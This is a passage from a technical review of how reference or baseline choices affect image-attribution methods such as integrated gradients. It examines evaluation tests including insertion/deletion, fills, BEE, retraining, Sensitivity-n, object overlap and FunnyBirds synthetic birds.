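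Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. But the boats had to fit into holes cut in the shape of seals, so the generator may have drawn unusually seal-like boats. In one case, the detector found no seal in one replacement but reported one in a similar replacement with a confidence of 0.45, just above the threshold of 0.40. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the generator's random seed, which makes the experiment reproducible but doesn't show how much the result depends on the seed.

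### Computing costs

The times below come from different years and graphics cards, so only large differences mean much. The last row is an estimate from the figure Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite for diffusion models, which is five days for 50,000 images on one A100 card.

| Method | Source of the filling | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference analysis | Gaussian, 10 samples per window | 20 to 70 minutes |
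| Yi and colleagues | PatchSampler, 8 samples per window | Up to 30 minutes |
| FIDO | CA-GAN | About 1 minute |
| LILI | LaMa | 12 seconds |
| LIME with diffusion | Stable Diffusion, 1,000 fillings | About 2.4 hours |

Prediction difference analysis is one of the slowest methods, even though its Gaussian is the simplest model in the table, because it runs the classifier so many times. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for a 10 by 10 window, and ten samples at each position require 462,250 runs. Moving the window in larger steps would reduce the number of runs, and Yi and colleagues estimate that this could cut their own method's running time to a couple of minutes.

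Diffusion takes 8.6 seconds per filling, which accounts for nearly all of the running time. LaMa adds only about 8 seconds for all 1,000 fillings. Drawing ten diffusion samples for each of LIME's masks would average out some of the inserted dogs, but it would take a full day for one photograph.

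## How reference choices are tested

Two references can give very different heat maps for the same photograph, and both maps may look reasonable. To compare them, researchers usually remove pixels in order of attribution and track how the classifier's output changes. But they have to replace the removed pixels with something, and this replacement is itself a reference.

### Insertion and deletion

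The usual pair of tests works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace the top few per cent with a fill, such as black, and record the classifier's output for the class. Continue down the ranking until only the fill is left.
3. For insertion, start from an image made entirely of the fill and restore the pixels in the same order, again recording the output at each step.
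4. Compute the area under each curve.

A good ranking should make the output fall quickly in deletion, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly in insertion, giving a large one. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring a set of positive scores changes neither result. The tests therefore don't check completeness or the size of the scores.

### A linear classifier with three pixels

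Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the fill can decide which method wins even for a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. With $d$ pixels, the first replacement affects all $d$ recorded outputs, the second affects $d-1$ of them, and so on. If $u_j$ is the $j$-th pixel removed, the outputs add up to

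$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^d (d-j+1)\,w_{u_j}(x_{u_j} - r_{u_j}).$$

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the deletion score for an image $x$ is smallest when the pixels with the largest $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ are replaced first, where $r$ is the test's fill. These values are exactly the integrated gradients (IG) scores with baseline $r$, so no method can beat IG with that baseline on this test.

In this example, the model is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ and the image is $(0.7, 0.9, 1)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The table gives the sum of the model's outputs during deletion, and a lower sum is better.

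| Explanation | Order of removal | Black fill | Mid-grey fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 1, 2, 3 | **3.8** | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| IG, mid-grey baseline | 2, 1, 3 | 4.1 | **10.6** | 17.1 |
| IG, white baseline | 3, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 11.0 | **16.0** |

Each baseline does best in the column with its own fill. All three explanations are exactly right about their own comparisons, but we can't use the test to determine which comparison is more useful.

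With a linear classifier, insertion adds no information to deletion. If one image keeps a set of pixels from the original $x$ and takes the rest from the fill image $r$, and another does the opposite, the classifier's outputs on the two always add up to $f(x) + f(r)$. The insertion and deletion sums therefore have a fixed total for a given fill, so the pixel ranking with the highest insertion sum also has the lowest deletion sum. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as Murphy and Shrestha did when they tested Reveal-IG, also leaves the order of the methods unchanged.

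In a second example, Picard and colleagues add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank these pixels by weight, largest first, then do best at deletion. This is wrong because the noise raises each pixel by 1/2 on average, so the sum is smallest when the pixels with the smallest weights are changed first. For the classifier above, starting with the largest weights gives 21.7, and starting with the smallest gives 19.7. With noise that averages zero, every ranking would tie. The mistake doesn't affect their broader point, shown in the table, that different fills favour different methods.

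### Rankings on ImageNet classifiers

Real classifiers aren't linear, so a match between reference and fill may matter less for them. For instance, Reveal-IG's large lead on positive scores came from a test with a blurred fill, although its own reference is noise.

Picard and colleagues compared more than a dozen attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including uniform colours, noise, shuffled pixels, and copies of the image with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one fill to the next under deletion, but was much steadier under insertion. They repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with nine fills. The deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and the insertion rankings varied more with the fill than they had for the ResNet.

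Insertion ranks methods more consistently across fills than deletion does, but that doesn't necessarily make it the better test. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from images closer to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the fill, which is out of distribution whatever the fill is. They argue that insertion therefore rewards methods that bring the image back into distribution in the fewest steps, and that this explains why its rankings agree.

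Most of the area under the deletion curve comes from the early steps, when the image is still nearly intact. Once the output has fallen, later steps add little area, however strange the images become. This makes deletion look safer than it is, because an early fall improves the score even if it happens only because a few black specks disrupt the classifier.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings less dependent on the fill. Picard and colleagues tried this on 12 methods with 10 fills and found that the rankings still varied with the fill. They suggest that the rankings looked stable in the original experiments because none of the fills used there removed much information.

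### Two requirements for a fill

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information from the image but keep the image in distribution. They measure how much information is removed by how much the classifier's logits drop, on average, as the fill replaces the photograph. To test whether the altered image stays in distribution, they measure the distance between the classifier's features for that image and its features for the nearest training image.

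None of the 11 fills did well on both measures. The fills that removed more information also moved the image farther from the training data. A fill can also add information. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet images made only of fill, it confidently assigned classes to most of them, much as the network in BARS did for a white image.

Some researchers reject generative filling because of the redrawing problem, where the model restores what was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, an inpainting model will replace the removed snow with more snow. In another case, two attribution methods selected quite different pixels for removal, but a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same image each time, so both methods got the same deletion score.

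Their own fill comes from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until the network responds in a chosen way. Here the goal is no response at all. Let $h$ be the features that enter the network's last layer. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method fixes the amplitudes $A$ at their average over the training images and searches for the phases $\varphi$ that minimise

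$$\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(A\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the search reaches zero, the logits are just the constants of the last layer. Fixing the amplitudes also keeps roughly the correlations between neighbouring pixels that photographs have and independent noise lacks. On the ResNet, this fill offered a better trade-off than the others.

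Some of that advantage arises because the fill is built to minimise the features, and the first measure rewards something close to low features. A good score on the second measure is less certain, because the distance from zero features to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest training feature vector, which may not be small. Many transformers also rescale their features just before the last layer, so the features can't all reach zero there.

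Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image and that a fill which ignores the surrounding pixels can't fully avoid the trade-off. A patch of it in the middle of a photograph still has visible edges. The fill also differs between classifiers, so their scores are based on different removals. The result for linear classifiers applies to this fill too. A test using the fill would favour IG with the same image as its baseline, so a better fill doesn't remove the bias from comparisons between references.

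### Letting the test choose the reference

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) chooses the reference separately for each test and image, because different references score best on different tests. The method, Baseline Exploration-Exploitation, chooses from five types of baseline: constant values, a blurred copy of the image, uniform noise, Gaussian noise centred on the image, and training images. It normally works on the activations of the network's last convolutional or attention layer instead of on pixels. On convolutional networks, it multiplies the gradients along the path by the activations themselves.

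The method treats the choice as a gambling problem in which each type is a slot machine with unknown odds. A copy of the classifier turns the image into a list of numbers $c$, the context. Each type $b$ has a vector of weights with estimated mean $g^b$ and precision $q^b$ (the inverse of the variance). Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector $w^b$ for every type and pick the type with the largest $c \cdot w^b$. Types with uncertain weights sometimes win, which is how BEE explores.
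2. Draw a baseline of that type and compute the heat map.
3. Run the chosen test on the map. Set the reward $y$ to 1 or −1, with 1 more likely the better the score is compared with earlier ones.
4. Move the mean to the vector $u$ that minimises
$$-\log\sigma(y\,u \cdot c) + \tfrac12\sum_i q^b_i\,(u_i - g^b_i)^2,$$
where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that gives probabilities. The first term favours weights that predict the reward, and the second resists large changes to weights that are already well established. The same step adjusts the network that computes $c$.
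5. Increase the precision, since the weights are now less uncertain.

After training on 5,000 images, BEE explains a new image by drawing eight baselines, computing a map from each and keeping the map that scores best on the test. A fine-tuned version also continues training on the image it is explaining.

On ResNet101, BEE with eight draws beat all ten competing methods on all eight tests. But each competitor had one map per image, while BEE could pick the best of eight using the same test that Barkan and colleagues then reported. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even when no map is better than the others. If the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, the best of eight would be about 1.4 above the average and the best of 64 about 2.3.

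The results change with the number of draws as expected from such selection. The table is for the version without fine-tuning. Its distribution of baselines stays fixed, so more draws only add more maps to select from.

| Maps per image | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.66 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 51.15 | 11.19 |
| 16 | 51.79 | 10.36 |
| 32 | 52.63 | 9.81 |
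| 64 | 53.12 | 8.47 |

About two thirds of fine-tuned BEE's lead over ordinary IG in insertion comes from moving to the last layer rather than from the reference. Ordinary IG scored 39.87, IG on the last layer 47.53, and fine-tuned BEE 51.73. When Barkan and colleagues applied fine-tuned BEE to pixels, insertion rose only from 39.87 to 42.13 and deletion improved from 13.49 to 13.01. Some other tests showed larger gains, such as a rise from 54.67 to 70.62 on one that gradually sharpens a blurred image.

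The reference that wins most often also differs between tests of the same classifier. Gaussian noise around the activations had the most wins for insertion (41%), and uniform noise had the most for deletion (51%). If one reference described the classifier best, and both tests measured that, the tests should agree more often. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that BEE is limited because it finds the best map for a single test, while users usually want a map that does well on several.

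Optimising for a test is legitimate if the user wants what the test measures. Someone who needs a small region that preserves the prediction can search for it directly, as FIDO does, but a high score then shows only that the search worked. To learn whether the reference improved the explanation, one could choose the reference by its insertion score and report the deletion score with a different fill. One could also choose the type of reference on training images and then draw only one reference of that type.

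### Twelve references for one method

Myana and colleagues kept the attribution method fixed and changed only its reference, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Their method, entropy-regularised IG, follows the same kind of path as IG but divides the output differently. At each step, it splits the change in output $df$ among the pixels according to their squared gradients $g_i^2$:

$$a_i = \int \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\,df.$$

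A larger $\tau$ spreads the credit more evenly, and they use $\tau = 3$. The shares add up to 1 at every step, so completeness holds.

The comparison covered twelve references: five solid colours (black, white, a random colour, and the mean and median of each channel), uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a blurred copy of the image, and four scrambled copies. The table gives the lowest and highest result across these references for EVA-02, a transformer, and ResNet101. The accuracy information curve measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the test restores pixels to a blurred image. The three overlap measures compare the map with an outline of the object. The stability measures record how much the map changes under small noise, so lower is better. The two noise estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where higher means cleaner.

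| Measure | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.549 to 0.618 | 0.425 to 0.492 |
| Accuracy information curve | 0.891 to 0.913 | 0.645 to 0.688 |
| Deletion | 0.537 to 0.659 | 0.325 to 0.376 |
| Overlap: intersection over union | 0.027 to 0.132 | 0.137 to 0.166 |
| Overlap: pixel accuracy | 0.695 to 0.706 | 0.644 to 0.658 |
| Overlap: F1 score | 0.043 to 0.203 | 0.208 to 0.247 |
| Stability: largest change | 0.00006 to 0.0002 | 0.00009 to 0.011 |
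| Stability: change per unit of distance | 0.0000014 to 0.0000052 | 0.0000038 to 0.0005 |
| Stability: relative change | 1.4 to 47.5 | 1.1 to 89.6 |
| Noise, filter estimate | 20.1 to 24.6 | 16.2 to 19.6 |
| Noise, patch estimate | 20.1 to 24.5 | 16.2 to 19.6 |

The five uniform colours gave similar results on most measures. On EVA-02, for example, their insertion results lay between 0.587 and 0.591. The exception was stability on ResNet101, where the largest change was more than 100 times as large with a random colour as with black.

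No other kind of reference was consistently better or worse. Compared with black, uniform noise improved insertion on EVA-02 by 4.5% but reduced intersection over union by 31%. On ResNet101, it lowered insertion by 7% but gave the best intersection over union of all twelve references. The tests conflicted even more clearly for Gaussian noise on EVA-02, where insertion rose from 0.591 to 0.612 while intersection over union fell from 0.132 to 0.032.

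These results apply to entropy-regularised IG and probably don't carry over to standard IG. The formula above omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel can score highly even with a black baseline. That factor is the most direct way the baseline affects standard IG, and without it the results for the uniform colours are likely to differ less. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons between methods still hold because all the methods shared one baseline. But they varied the baseline only for their own method, so another choice could have helped or hurt standard IG more than it did theirs.

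### Retraining and filling from neighbours

A retraining test replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a fill, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. This avoids testing a classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, because the new classifier has learned from images that contain the fill.

However, this measures how much information about the class the removed pixels held, which may differ from what the original classifier used. If a photograph shows two goldfish and the original relied on one, the new classifier can learn to use the other, so accuracy hardly falls even though the explanation was right. The test also takes a lot of computation, since comparing 12 references at five levels of removal requires 60 training runs, even without repeats to average out chance.

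Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose an explanation of a handwritten 8 marks exactly the pixels of the strokes, and the test paints them grey. The new classifier can recognize a grey 8 as easily as a white one. A reference whose explanations mark the digit exactly may therefore score worse than one whose explanations mark scattered pixels.

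Rong and colleagues' remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the removed region harder to see and needs no retraining. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four side neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four corner neighbours 1/12. If the side neighbours average 0.6 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. Where neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the smoothness. They report that, with this method, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first were more consistent with those from removing the least important first.

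This is a good check on whether one reference still beats another when the fill is less conspicuous. But the fill is itself a fairly specific reference. Removing a single pixel now changes the output only if the pixel differs from its surroundings, which should favour explanations that compare the image with a blurred copy. In a large hole, the average also becomes a smooth patch that may be almost as unusual an input for a classifier as grey.

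### Random subsets of pixels

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that uses the size of the scores as well as their order. An attribution satisfies **Sensitivity-n** if, for every set of $n$ pixels, the scores add up to the change in output from removing those pixels. Completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of pixels.

A method can pass for one $n$ and fail for another. With a black baseline, IG gives each pixel a score of 1/2 for the toy classifier $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Removing both pixels lowers the output by 1, which equals the sum of their scores, so IG passes for $n = 2$. Removing either pixel alone also lowers the output by 1, so IG fails for $n = 1$. Because methods generally fail for some $n$ when the classifier is nonlinear, Ancona and colleagues draw many random sets of each size and compute the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. Murphy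 and Shrestha report this kind of test in their "random subsets" column, where Reveal-IG had the highest correlation, at only 0.08.

The choice of fill also affects the result of this test. For the linear classifier with three pixels, replacing each pixel in turn with black lowers the output by 2.1, 1.8 and 1.0. The IG scores with a black baseline equal these drops, so the correlation is 1. The correlation with the same drops is 0.56 for a mid-grey baseline and −0.84 for a white one.

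A high correlation shows that a reference's scores predict the effect of one kind of removal. Such scores suit someone who wants to know what happens when pixels turn black, but the correlation doesn't show that black is the right comparison for another question. Because every set has the same size, adding a constant to all the scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test can't detect an error in their total.

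### Overlap with the object

Another approach removes no pixels. It keeps the part of the heat map above some threshold and compares this region with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The match can be measured by intersection over union, which divides the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers, or by pixel accuracy, which is the share of pixels that both label alike. When most pixels belong to the background, a map can have high pixel accuracy even if it marks almost nothing. This happened on one vision transformer, where a method that Myana and colleagues tested had an intersection over union of just 0.007 but a pixel accuracy of 0.696, close to the best method's 0.711.

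Overlap measures how well an attribution map matches the object's location, but a classifier may rely on other parts of the image. For a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map would highlight the snow and score badly. A reference that moved the attribution onto the dog would score better and hide the fault that the user needs to find. A method that ignored the classifier and outlined the most prominent object could score best.

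Overlap and the removal tests gave opposite results when Myana and colleagues tried a version of their method that gives each pixel's share the sign of its gradient. Intersection over union rose on all six classifiers, while insertion and deletion both got worse. On DeiT3, another transformer, intersection over union rose from 0.118 to 0.248, but insertion fell from 0.732 to 0.436 and deletion worsened from 0.556 to 0.774. Myana and colleagues explain that contributions from the background tend to change sign along the path and cancel out, which leaves the object. These results show that better overlap can't replace a test of what the classifier used. They don't prove that the signed maps are less faithful, because the removal tests have their own faults.

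Overlap between the attribution and the object is informative when other evidence shows that the classifier relies on the object. For example, the seal detector stopped detecting seals after ice or water replaced them in the images. A reference that puts most of the attribution on the surrounding ice would look doubtful in that case.

### Synthetic images

With synthetic images, one can know which pixels determine the label, but a classifier may still use others. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) therefore separate two kinds of correct answer, the features that cause the label in the data and the features that influence the classifier's output. An explanation should identify the features that influence the output, even if the classifier has learned to use the wrong ones.

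Several earlier benchmarks rely on the first kind. Some paste objects onto scenes, and others build mosaics from images of different classes and check whether the attribution falls on the tiles of the right class. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that the mosaic test checks the location of the attribution but not its amount, and that the pasted objects only allow comparisons between classifiers. A network trained to tell a cross from other shapes may also have learned to count bright pixels instead, and then the position of the cross is the wrong standard for judging the attribution.

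FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, measures the second kind. Each bird consists of separate parts, such as a beak and wings, that the software can leave out when it draws the image. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting fall in the output,

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the same picture without the part. No grey patch or inpainting model is involved. The altered picture is also in distribution, provided that the training images included birds with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

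Myana and colleagues used FunnyBirds to compare attribution methods. For each bird, they summed the scores within each part and compared the resulting ranking of parts with the ranking by $g_j$. IG's average rank correlation was 0.18 on ResNet-50, 0.34 on VGG16 and 0.30 on a vision transformer. SmoothGrad, which has no reference, reached 0.09, 0.42 and 0.56 on the same models, in the same order. To test references the same way, one would keep the method fixed and change only the baseline, for example from black to a set of other birds.

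Even here, the correct answer depends on a comparison with a bird that lacks the part. Like occlusion, removing one part at a time can miss parts that can substitute for each other, such as the two wings. FunnyBirds therefore includes other checks, such as whether the high-scoring parts alone are enough to preserve the prediction.

A reference that does well on these birds has passed a test with a known answer, but only for one classifier and one kind of removal. The result may not hold for photographs, which have no list of separate parts and often have backgrounds that carry information about the class.
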